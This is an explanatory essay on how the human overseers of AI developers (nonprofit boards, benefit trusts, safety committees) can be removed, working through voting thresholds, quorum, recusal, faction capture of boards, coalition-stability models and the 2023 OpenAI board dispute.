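# Voting thresholds, recusal and quorum rules for removing the overseers of AI developers

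## The bodies that oversee AI developers and how their members lose their seats

Most companies answer to their shareholders. A few of the companies that build advanced AI also answer to a body whose job is to hold them to a public mission, such as a nonprofit board or a trust that elects directors. The members of such a body, called overseers here, have formal power to check the developer as directors, trustees or safety committee members. They keep that power only while they hold their seats, so it matters who can remove them and by what vote.

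A hypothetical board has seven directors, four of whom usually side with management. A simple majority can remove a director and fill an empty seat, but changing the bylaws takes five votes. The four vote to remove a critic and give the seat to an ally, which gives them the five votes they need to rewrite the bylaws. They can also win the next removal vote even if one of them votes against it. The four directors who vote together on removals and appointments are a faction, and they are capturing the board one member at a time through lawful steps.

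### Boards, share classes, trusts and benefit corporations

A board of directors has final authority over a company. It hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, but the directors depend on whoever elects them. In an ordinary startup, the board answers to the stockholders, and a group of venture capital firms often owns most of the votes (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Anyone with a majority of the votes therefore has indirect power over the chief executive. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard professor of corporate governance whom Wang and Binnie quote, points out that the board usually decides whether to dismiss a chief executive, and that controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board. A controlling shareholder can also keep a chief executive in place by replacing the directors who want a dismissal.

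A company can divide its shares into classes with different claims on profits and different voting rights. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 with five classes, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google, carry the same claim on profits but no vote except where the law requires one. The single Class T share carries no claim on profits, but its holder elects a majority of the board. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that multiple classes have become much more common, with 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 having more than one class, compared with about 10%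 over the previous four and a half decades.

A trust holds the Class T share. In a trust, trustees control property on behalf of other people or for a stated purpose, and may not use it for their own benefit. The property is usually money or land, but here it is a special class of stock that gives the trustees the power to elect directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

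Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its listing, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal form determines what directors must weigh but not who picks them. In a public benefit corporation with ordinary voting rules, investors choose all the directors.

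### The kinds of overseeing body

A nonprofit board can oversee a company and appoint its directors. The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs OpenAI's business, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

A trust that elects directors has a narrower role. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses and removes four of the company's seven directors, by Stokel-Walker's count, and the founders' votes decide the other three.

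A safety committee is a smaller group with a specific power over the developer's products. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. However, a group with "safety" in its name may advise rather than oversee. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, but Stokel-Walker notes that the chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final decision. Fan and Nguyen want company law to require a board-level safety committee in every AI startup.

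An outside advisory board consists of experts whom a company invites to comment on its plans. The company can usually ignore the advice, and it can stop asking for it. These experts count as overseers only if the company has given their advice some formal effect, for example by promising not to release a model without their consent.

A public regulator draws its power from law, and the developer has no vote on who runs it. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on safety, reports that the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model on national security grounds within days of its public release in June 2026. Regulators can also lose their independence, but politicians remove the people who run them, and the developer's bylaws don't affect the process.

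### Most developers have no protected overseer

Overseers have some protection if the people they oversee cannot remove them on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in giving overseers this protection. Of the nine developers the Future of Life Institute covers, it lists six simply as for-profit companies or parts of one: Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. The ninth, xAI, gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024.

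Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet. Alphabet's Class A and Class B shareholders elect all ten of its directors at one annual meeting, according to its proxy statement (Alphabet, 2026). The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of Google DeepMind's executives. SHARE (2026), a Canadian group that organises shareholder campaigns, objected that no committee of Alphabet's board had a written mandate to oversee AI, and asked for one in the audit committee's charter. Shareholders voted the proposal down in June. SHARE was campaigning, and its account omits the board's separate Risk & Compliance Committee. Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary* records that the board set up this committee in October 2025. The members of such committees are directors, who need shareholders' votes to stay on the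 board.

SHARE says Meta has assigned oversight of AI to a board committee. But Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns about 13% of the company and controls about 60% of the votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). A committee member who displeased him could not win another term without his votes.

xAI has moved furthest from outside control. It became a benefit corporation under Nevada law in April 2023, ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, and went on describing itself in court as a benefit corporation into 2025, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, then absorbed it in February 2026. Under SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes, and the Class B holders elect a majority of the board. Musk is chief executive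 and chairs that board. On the eve of the company's listing in June, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes at more than 82%. Sen, Kerber and McGee quote the company's statement that Musk can "elect, remove or fill any vacancy" among the directors whom the Class B shares choose.

SpaceX has strong protection against removal, but it covers Musk, the person an overseer would need to check. Wang and Binnie report that the company's rules give him an effective veto over his own removal. In their *Letter to SpaceX*, three public pension officials, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, expected the company's use of Texas law to make sitting directors and officers harder to remove as well. SpaceX has also barred anyone with less than 3% of its shares from suing directors on the company's behalf, according to Fortune (2026).

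### How a seat changes hands

A removal vote is the most visible way to empty a seat, but a rule that blocks only such votes leaves the other ways open.

- Removal ends a member's term early, by a vote of whoever holds that power. Some rules allow removal at will, with no reason given. Others allow it only for cause, meaning on listed grounds such as misconduct or incapacity.
- Non-renewal happens when a term runs out and nobody reappoints the member. No one has to make a case or win a vote against the member. On a staggered board the terms end in different years, so that one election cannot replace everyone. Alphabet's ten directors, by contrast, all stand at once.
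- Resignation is voluntary in form, though a member may resign under heavy pressure. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 were gone within days, after a revolt by employees and investors.
- Loss of eligibility occurs when a member stops meeting a condition of the seat. Anthropic's trustees, for instance, hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors, as Anthropic describes them. Conditions like these keep out conflicts of interest. They also give some power to whoever decides whether a member still meets them. Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, a director whose main job changes materially must notify the chair, and a committee of the board then reviews whether the director still qualifies and recommends what to do.
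- Abolition removes the body and all its seats together. A milder version leaves the members in place and takes away their subject. In October 2025 Alphabet's board took civil and human rights out of its audit committee's remit, and SHARE complains that no other committee clearly picked them up.

A faction that can remove members gains much less if it has no say over who replaces them. Some bodies, such as the Long-Term Benefit Trust, fill their own seats. According to Anthropic, the existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. This keeps investors out of the choice, but it would also let a faction that gained a majority of the trustees keep choosing people who agree with it, unless another rule prevented this.

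### Two-thirds of whom?

The removal threshold is the share of votes needed to remove a member. Drafters often write it as a fraction, such as two-thirds, without saying what it is a fraction of, which leaves the threshold undefined. The two most common bases are the members in office, meaning everyone who currently holds a seat, and the members present, meaning those who attend the meeting. Quorum and recusal rules also affect the count. A quorum is the minimum attendance the body needs to act validly. Recusal means abstaining from a decision because of a personal interest in it, and the rules must state whether a recused member still counts towards the total.

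Suppose a body has nine seats, two of them empty. Its quorum is a majority of the seven members in office, so four. Five members meet to consider removing one of them. That member recuses, another abstains, and the other three vote two to one for removal.

| Two-thirds of | Number counted | Votes needed | Result of the 2–1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seats, filled or empty | 9 | 6 | Member stays |
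| Members in office | 7 | 5 | Member stays |
| Members in office, without the recused member | 6 | 4 | Member stays |
| Members present | 5 | 4 | Member stays |
| Votes cast for or against | 3 | 2 | Member goes |

Under the last rule, two people out of seven can remove a colleague, and the vote would still count as a two-thirds majority under the bylaws. Nobody could lose a seat at this meeting under the top two rules, because only four of those attending were free to vote.

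Vacancies are common enough that it matters whether a voting threshold counts all seats or only members in office. Lichtenberg reports that one of the five seats on Anthropic's trust was vacant in October 2026. A hypothetical two-thirds rule for that body would require four votes if it counted seats and three if it counted members in office. Alphabet's guidelines avoid this kind of ambiguity by requiring directors to win a majority of the voting power of the shares present at the meeting, in person or by proxy, and entitled to vote. Shareholders who neither attend nor send a proxy are therefore not counted, while abstaining at the meeting has the same effect as voting no.

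### Protection for good and bad overseers alike

Entrenchment means protecting office-holders or rules from change by those who would otherwise have the power to change them. A high removal threshold, a requirement of cause and a long term all entrench an overseer. They protect an overseer who is lazy, mistaken or beholden to someone just as well as one who is right about a dangerous model. If a faction has already captured the body, the same rules protect the faction.

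Warren Buffett and Alphabet's founders used extra voting power to fund bets that took a decade to succeed, but many other protected owners entrenched failure, according to *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (Tian, 2026). These owners were protecting their own control, so their cases are at best a rough guide to overseers, who have no stake in the profits and whose failures may not show up in a share price.

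Whoever writes the removal rules must do so before knowing who will hold the seats. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of Anthropic's five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Strong protection against removal makes a bad choice harder to undo. If protection is weak, whoever can gather enough votes can remove an overseer, and they may be the people the overseer was meant to restrain. Outsiders often struggle to tell good overseers from bad ones. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed, because the law does not require companies to publish much about it.

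## How many votes it takes to capture a board one member at a time

If all n members in office vote, including the one facing removal, a simple majority is n/2, rounded down, plus one. A threshold of at least a fraction q requires q × n votes, rounded up. For example, two-thirds of eight members is 5.33, so a removal takes six votes.

| Members in office | Simple majority | Two-thirds | Three-quarters |
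|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Rounding matters a lot on boards this small. With six members, the size of OpenAI's board in November 2023, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority both take four votes. Absences and recusals can lower the number of votes needed if the rule counts only the people who vote.

### A faction of five on a board of nine

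Suppose a nine-member board splits five to four, and the five vote together on every removal and appointment. Under a simple majority, they have exactly the five votes needed to remove their first opponent. Removing the second also takes five votes, because eight members remain. With seven members left, a removal takes only four votes, so the faction can remove its last two opponents with a vote to spare. It then holds every occupied seat without having filled any vacancies.

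Filling the vacated seats makes the faction's position safer. If it leaves the first seat empty, it has five of eight votes and needs all five, so one ally who votes no can block the second removal. If it gives the seat to an ally, it has six of nine votes and needs only five. Each removal followed by a friendly appointment moves one vote from the opposition to the faction.

Under a threshold of two-thirds of members in office, the same five people cannot remove anyone, because removal takes six votes whether the board has nine members or eight. But overseers also leave because they fall ill, take another job or reach the end of a term. If one of the four opponents resigns and a majority may fill the seat, the five can outvote the remaining three and appoint an ally. The faction then has six of the nine votes, exactly two-thirds, and can remove the other three one at a time.

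The next table shows how many opponents must leave for other reasons before a faction on a nine-member board can remove the rest. "Refilled" means a majority of the members in office can fill a vacancy, and "empty" means nobody fills it.

| Faction size | Simple majority, refilled | Simple majority, empty | Two-thirds, refilled | Two-thirds, empty | Three-quarters, refilled | Three-quarters, empty |
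|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a nine-member board, a faction of four can take over if two of its opponents leave and neither is replaced before the other goes. After the first departure, the board splits four to four and neither side can fill the seat. After the second, the four are a majority of the seven remaining members and can fill both vacancies. That gives them six of nine votes, which meets the two-thirds threshold.

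A higher removal threshold mostly delays a faction that already has a majority. If vacated seats are refilled, raising the threshold from a simple majority to two-thirds makes a faction of five wait for one departure, and raising it to three-quarters makes it wait for two. On a board with short terms, those departures may come soon.

### Why the rule for filling seats matters as much

A high threshold for removing board members offers less protection if filling seats takes fewer votes. If removal takes two-thirds but appointment takes a simple majority, a faction with a simple majority can fill each vacancy with someone who will vote for removal, until it has two-thirds of the board.

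The obvious fix is to require two-thirds of members in office for appointments as well as removals, but this only raises the number of opponents who must leave from one to two. After one opponent resigns, the faction's five members are one vote short of filling the seat, so they must either find a candidate whom at least one opponent will accept or wait. If a second opponent leaves, five votes out of seven meet both thresholds, and the faction can remove the remaining two opponents and choose all the replacements.

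If the voting threshold is based on all nine seats, filled or empty, removing or appointing a member always takes six votes, so a faction of five needs a sixth vote however many opponents leave. But this rule can also paralyze the board. Three opponents out of eight members can keep a vacancy open indefinitely, and if the board shrinks to five members, even a unanimous vote cannot fill a seat. The rule therefore needs a fallback, such as an outside body that makes the appointment after a set number of months.

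The rule on board size needs the same protection. If a simple majority can create seats and fill them, the faction of five can add three seats and appoint three allies without waiting for anyone to leave. It would then have eight of twelve votes, exactly two-thirds.

*Corporate Board Dynamics* (Schmeiser, 2009) models how sitting directors use appointments to keep control of a board. In American public companies at the time, shareholders formally elected the directors, but the sitting directors usually nominated a single candidate who ran unopposed. In the model, the board has a fixed size and one director retires in each period. The directors choose a replacement by majority vote from two candidates, an insider with financial ties to the company and an outsider without them. A board of insiders who would rather not monitor management will not hire outsiders who would, so the insiders keep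 their majority by filling vacancies as directors retire, without removing anyone.

Schmeiser also used the model to test two rules that American stock exchanges introduced in 2003. Both the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq required a majority of outside directors, and the New York exchange also required a nominating committee made up of outsiders. Either rule could benefit shareholders in the model, but only when directors considered how a new colleague would vote on later appointments. Requiring an outside majority also left the board less able to respond to a company's short-term needs. Requiring a nominating committee of outsiders could hurt shareholders if the outsiders had aims of their own, because it might remove the obstacle that had kept them from hiring insiders whom shareholders did not want. A drafter who wants to protect a public mission rather than shareholder value can still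 use the same method, restricting who may fill a seat as well as how many votes it takes to fill it.

Cai and Feng model a similar body in *A Theory of Organizational Dynamics*. All its members value a candidate's quality equally, but whichever type of member is in the majority controls how the organisation shares out its gains. A vote on a vacancy can therefore affect who controls those gains, so members may have a reason to pass over the better candidate.

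A faction also has to consider whom its appointees will vote for. In *Voting for Voters*, Barberà, Maschler and Shalev (1998) modelled a society whose members admit new members, who can then vote on later admissions. They found that a member may do best by delaying a friend's admission, or even by admitting an enemy.

In one of their examples, a single founder has five friends among the candidates and four rounds in which to admit people. Each friend has a friend of their own whom the founder dislikes. If the founder admits only the five friends in the first round, they admit their own five friends in the second. The founder does better by also admitting a certain enemy at the start. With that enemy inside, the second group would, once admitted, promptly let in somebody the founder's friends dislike, so the founder's friends keep the second group out until the last round. If the founder gains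 one point for each round spent with a friend and loses one for each round with an enemy, the founder finishes with about 11 points instead of 4.

The model differs greatly from a board fight, since one vote is enough to admit someone and nobody can ever be expelled. It still shows why a count of "allies" is less reliable than it looks, because a new overseer may support the faction on the next removal but prefer different people for later seats.

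### Fear of being next

So far the faction has voted as a bloc, but its members may not trust one another enough to keep doing so. A member who helps remove four colleagues might be the fifth one removed, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to take part in the first removal.

Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled this logic for dictatorships in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), and Egorov and Sonin give a shorter version in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026). Each member of a ruling group has some amount of power, and any subgroup with more than half of the total can permanently expel everyone else. Those who remain divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so each gains from having fewer colleagues. They can then expel more members, and no promise to stop is binding.

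A member deciding whether to join a purge therefore has to consider whether the surviving group would hold together. In the model, a group is stable if no smaller stable group within it has more than half of its power. A group of one is stable by definition, and the stability of larger groups can be worked out from there.

Suppose that members have almost equal power, with differences just large enough that two groups of the same size never tie.

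- In a group of two, the slightly stronger member expels the other, so two is unstable.
- In a group of three, any two members could expel the third. But the weaker of those two would then be the next to go, and so refuses to take part. Three is stable.
- In a group of four, five or six, some set of three outweighs the rest. Those three can expel everyone else and know that they will be safe afterwards, so all these sizes are unstable.
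- In a group of seven, a purge needs at least four people. A surviving group of four, five or six would split again, and those who would lose out in the second round refuse to join the first. Seven is stable.
- In any group of eight to fourteen, some set of seven outweighs the rest and can safely stop at seven. A group of fifteen needs at least eight people for a purge and has no stable group of that size to shrink to, so fifteen is stable.

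The stable sizes are 2<sup>k</sup> − 1 for each positive whole number k, so each is twice the previous one plus one.

For the nine-member board, the theory predicts that seven members will remove two, rather than that the faction of five will remove the other four. The five have enough votes, but three of them could then expel the other two, so anyone who expects to be one of those two should vote no at the start. Seven members could safely remove two because the purge would stop once the board had seven members.

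The result depends on how the board breaks ties. Egorov and Sonin show that if every member has one vote and a tied motion fails, the stable sizes are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Two members are now safe together because neither can outvote the other, but in a group of three, two can expel the third and stop there. Under these rules, eight members of the nine-member board could remove the ninth and then be safe from one another. Giving the chair a casting vote brings back the first sequence, provided the remaining members always have a chair.

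A nine-member board is not safe under a higher threshold either. If removal takes two-thirds of members in office and everyone has one vote, the same reasoning gives stable sizes of 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11. Seven of the nine could remove the other two and stop. Choosing a board's size from any of these sequences would be a mistake, because adding or losing one member, or treating ties differently, changes the answer.

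That sensitivity means a single departure can make a stable board unstable. With one vote each, a board of eight is stable, but if one member resigns, four of the remaining seven can expel the other three without fear of a further round. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin illustrated the same effect with the struggle after Stalin's death, giving five Soviet leaders power in the proportions 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, with Beria at 10 and Stalin at 20. The other four could expel Stalin by 22 units to 20, but they hold back because the three weakest (Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin), with 12 units between them, would then expel Beria. In their account, the five are therefore stable while Stalin is alive, and the three weakest expel Beria once Stalin dies.

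Egorov and Sonin also cite research finding that ruling coalitions in African governments tend to be large and to include ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their populations. That fits the idea that a broad group can hold together without a dominant leader. The research does not test the particular sizes above, and ethnic groups sharing power in a state are only loosely comparable to nine overseers.

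### How much members care about the future

Fear of being removed next only restrains people who value their seats beyond the next vote. Roberts (2015) formalizes this condition in *Dynamic voting in clubs*. In the model, members vote by majority on the size of their club, and they join and leave in a fixed order of seniority, so everyone knows who would leave first. In one version, each member wants the smallest club that still includes them.

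Suppose a club of eight shares a fixed benefit equally, and a club of four would be stable. Cutting the club takes five votes, so the four most senior members need the fifth member's vote. A cut to five would raise the fifth member's share from an eighth to a fifth, but the club of five would then vote to become a club of four, removing the fifth member. The fifth member therefore chooses between a fifth of the benefit for one period followed by nothing, and an eighth of it in every period. The fifth member refuses the cut if each period is worth at least three-eighths as much as the one before it, and accepts otherwise.

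In Roberts's model, when members are patient enough, each stable club size is twice the one before, from four to eight to sixteen. When they are impatient, the club keeps halving until it reaches a size that is stable for some other reason. An overseer with a year left to serve, or with a well-paid job waiting, is like an impatient member and has less reason to resist a purge.

Roberts also found that this kind of stability is fragile. Five members of the club of eight would be better off in a club of five, but the club stays at eight because the cut requires the vote of the fifth member, who would be removed next. If something unexpected changes that calculation, the club shrinks, and it does not grow back to eight when members become cautious again.

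### What these models leave out

In these models, the remaining members of a ruling group or club gain from every expulsion because fewer people share the prize. Overseers often have no such incentive. Anthropic's trustees, for example, hold no equity in the company, so a smaller body would not make any of them richer. Their disputes are more likely to be about whether to release a model or dismiss a chief executive. A faction that agrees on such a question has no obvious reason to expel its own members once its opponents are gone, so they have little to fear from the first removal. For such a faction, the vote count is a better guide to whether it can capture the board than the theory of purges.

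The purge models also assume that expelled members are not replaced. Each expulsion shrinks the group, so the survivors have to worry about their own majority. A board that refills its seats stays at nine while the faction grows. The original five may still have reason to worry, because after four removals they share the board with four newcomers, and two of the five could join the newcomers to form a majority. But that danger depends on who is appointed, so a faction can reduce it by choosing carefully.

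Board members with equal votes can have unequal power. A chair may decide when a removal comes to a vote, and a chief executive with a board seat has staff and information that part-time directors lack. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin allow for unequal power, but a drafter cannot measure it, and small differences in it can reverse the prediction. The models' predictions also depend on each member reasoning several rounds ahead and expecting everyone else to do the same. For example, in the group of three, the purge goes ahead if the weaker of the two plotters trusts the stronger one.

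Finally, nobody outside the group has a say in these models. Investors, employees and courts can make a purge harder, or force one that no majority of the board wanted, as happened at OpenAI after Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023. Egorov and Sonin describe a world with no binding promises as the extreme case, and contrast it with democracies, where established procedures and independent courts hold people to their commitments. A board's bylaws can also hold its members to their commitments if a court will enforce the bylaws and the faction lacks the votes to rewrite them.

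## The 2023 OpenAI board fight

At the start of 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had nine board members. Three left during the year: Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn who invested in other AI companies; Shivon Zilis, who had advised both OpenAI and Elon Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. Nobody replaced them. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

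That autumn, the insiders discussed removing Toner. In November, Sutskever joined the three outsiders in removing Altman and Brockman.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit that Musk brought in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Most of the people involved in the board fight testified under oath in the case. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that at the 2026 trial in Oakland, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not settle who was right in the board fight.

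### What the bylaws allowed

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the bylaws that took effect in January 2016. The directors were also the corporation's only members, and as members they alone could elect and remove directors, set the size of the board and amend the bylaws. They could remove a director at any time, with or without cause.

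With six members in office, a removal took four votes if everyone attended. Four members could also remove a colleague by signing a written consent, without a meeting or any notice to the others. The bylaws did not require a director to abstain from a vote on their own removal. The conflict-of-interest clause covered contracts and transactions, although directors also had to follow any separate conflict policy OpenAI adopted. Based on the text of the bylaws alone, Toner could vote on her own removal, and the three insiders were one vote short. Three votes out of five would have been enough if she had been left out of the count.

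The insiders could also have tried to remove Toner at a meeting, where removal needed only a majority of the members present and the quorum was a majority of those in office. The table assumes that all three insiders attend and vote to remove her, and that any outsider who attends votes against.

| Outsiders attending | Members present | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | Toner stays |
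| 2 | 5 | 3 | Toner goes |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Toner goes |
| 0 | 3 | No quorum | Toner stays |

The outsiders could protect Toner if they all attended or all stayed away, but not if only some of them attended. Attending was fairly easy, since joining by telephone counted as being present and a special meeting normally required at least 48 hours' notice. If Toner had attended and abstained, she would still have counted as present, so her abstention would have had the effect of a vote against her removal.

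The 2016 text may not have been in force in 2023. It capped the board at seven, so either the members had raised that limit by then or the board had exceeded it. The majority rule seems to have still applied, at least for dismissing the chief executive. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as a paid expert for Musk, concluded that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could do this until October 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

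The 2017 filing also contains a drafting error. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation provided that the corporation would have no members, but its bylaws gave the members every power over board seats. Under Delaware law, the certificate normally overrides the bylaws, so a director who lost a seat could have used the mismatch to challenge the removal in court, unless OpenAI had since fixed it.

### The attempt to remove Toner

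OpenAI's leaders had considered removing directors before. Brockman testified that he, Sutskever and Altman thought about voting Musk off the board during their 2017 dispute over control, according to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*. Brockman and Sutskever decided it felt wrong. Several directors later wanted to remove Zilis, who had twins with Musk while on the board. Brockman said the board held a vote and that he and Sutskever persuaded the others to let her stay. After Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT in February 2023, Brockman wanted D'Angelo removed, or at least recused from some matters.

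Toner's seat came into question in October 2023, after she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. According to Fortune (2024), Toner said Altman responded by lying to other directors to push her off the board. A more specific version emerged at the trial. Altman told Sutskever that another director had suggested Toner resign, but that director denied saying so, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's live coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

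Two of the insiders have confirmed under oath that they favoured her departure. Sutskever said he had discussed with Altman whether Toner should be asked to leave, and had expressed support "at least at one point" (*Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). He considered the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a board member. According to WIRED, Brockman testified that he too had supported removing Toner, but gave no reason.

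These admissions are good evidence that the insiders wanted Toner gone, because Sutskever and Brockman were describing their own positions. The evidence that Altman lied to try to remove her is weaker, because it comes from people who fired him. The Mendocino Voice reported that when Altman was asked at trial about former colleagues who had testified that he misled them, he said he disagreed.

The alleged lie would have been useful in two ways. Toner might have resigned if she believed her colleagues wanted her out, and a resignation requires no vote. If another outsider had really turned against her, the insiders would have had the fourth vote they needed.

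### Would removing Toner have given Altman lasting control?

In a passage that Willison (2023) quoted the day after OpenAI announced Altman's return, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that expelling Toner would have given Altman a temporary majority on the board. In Gwern's account, Altman could have used that majority to appoint a replacement and then further directors who agreed with him, leaving him in permanent control of the only body that oversaw him. Gwern added that the directors all understood this, which was why they had failed to agree on anyone to fill the empty seats.

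Removing Toner by a vote required four of the six directors, as shown above, so Altman first needed an outsider's vote, a poorly attended meeting or her resignation. Once she had gone, the three insiders would have outnumbered the two remaining outsiders and could have filled a seat with their three votes out of five. But Altman's majority would have depended on Sutskever. The next table counts Sutskever separately and assumes everyone votes.

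| Stage | Altman, Brockman and new allies | Sutskever | Outsiders | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Toner leaves | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 of 6 |
| After Toner leaves | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| One ally appointed | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Two allies appointed | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 of 7 |

If Toner had left the board, Sutskever and the two remaining outside directors would initially still have had the votes to remove Altman, three to two. Appointing one Altman ally would have protected him by splitting the board evenly, and appointing a second would have given him a majority without Sutskever. Gwern's argument therefore holds if Sutskever would have stayed loyal to Altman until both allies had joined, which might have taken only one board meeting.

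It is doubtful that he would have done so. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures during 2023 created that opportunity. His testimony supports Gwern's claim that the directors were counting votes, at least in Sutskever's case. It also shows that if Altman was relying on Sutskever as a safe third vote, he was wrong.

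"Perpetual" is also too strong a word for this control. A majority of four on a board of seven could have dropped its remaining critics at the annual election of directors and rewritten the bylaws to protect itself. But until it rewrote them, one defection would have been enough to end the majority. Altman's intent is the hardest part of the argument to test. Gwern inferred it from Altman's experience as an investor and chief executive.

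### How four directors removed Altman and Brockman

Toner testified that the plan to fire Altman started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about him, according to the same live blog (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). In her 2024 account, the directors were already discussing his dismissal when he tried to push her out, and the attempt further damaged their trust in him. The plan therefore did not begin with the dispute over her paper.

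Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the outsiders' request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent it to the three outsiders as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

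On 16 November 2023, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Brockman learned in an eight-minute call that he had lost his board seat and that Altman had been fired (Lopatto, 2026), and he soon quit.

If the 2016 bylaws still applied, the four could do all this without warning only by removing Altman and Brockman as directors first. A majority of the members could remove directors by written consent, so four signatures out of six would have been enough. The board could dismiss a chief executive without a meeting only if every director consented, and a meeting would have meant giving Altman and Brockman notice. With both men removed, the four would have been the whole board and could have dismissed Altman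 unanimously without a meeting.

### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman testified that he was completely shocked by his removal. The directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain further, according to Lopatto and Field (2026) on The Verge's live blog. He said he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. He also regretted "misunderstandings" with the board. One of the directors' complaints was his undisclosed role in OpenAI's startup fund. He said he had held it temporarily for tax reasons and never received any money from it.

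The law firm WilmerHale later investigated Altman's firing for a special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

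The review was less independent than an inquiry by a regulator or court would have been, because Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but was too far removed to judge the investigation. Zilis complained at trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Toner's testimony is consistent with the review on the main point. Fortune (2026) reported that she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause. But trust and safety are hard to separate in this case. Field recounts that some of the alleged dishonesty concerned OpenAI's safety processes. Outside directors also have little way to check whether a product is safe if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them, and Toner learned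 of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter.

### Why the decision lasted only days

The four directors had enough votes to fire Altman but lacked the staff's support. More than 750 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had offered to hire them all. Many also had money at stake, because an investor had paused a deal that would have let them sell their shares. Murati was the first to sign the letter, even though she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman.

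The directors held out at first. On Sunday, two days after announcing the firing, they publicly stood by it and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. They also discussed merging with Anthropic and letting its leaders take over. Sutskever opposed the idea and said it went no further because Anthropic saw practical obstacles.

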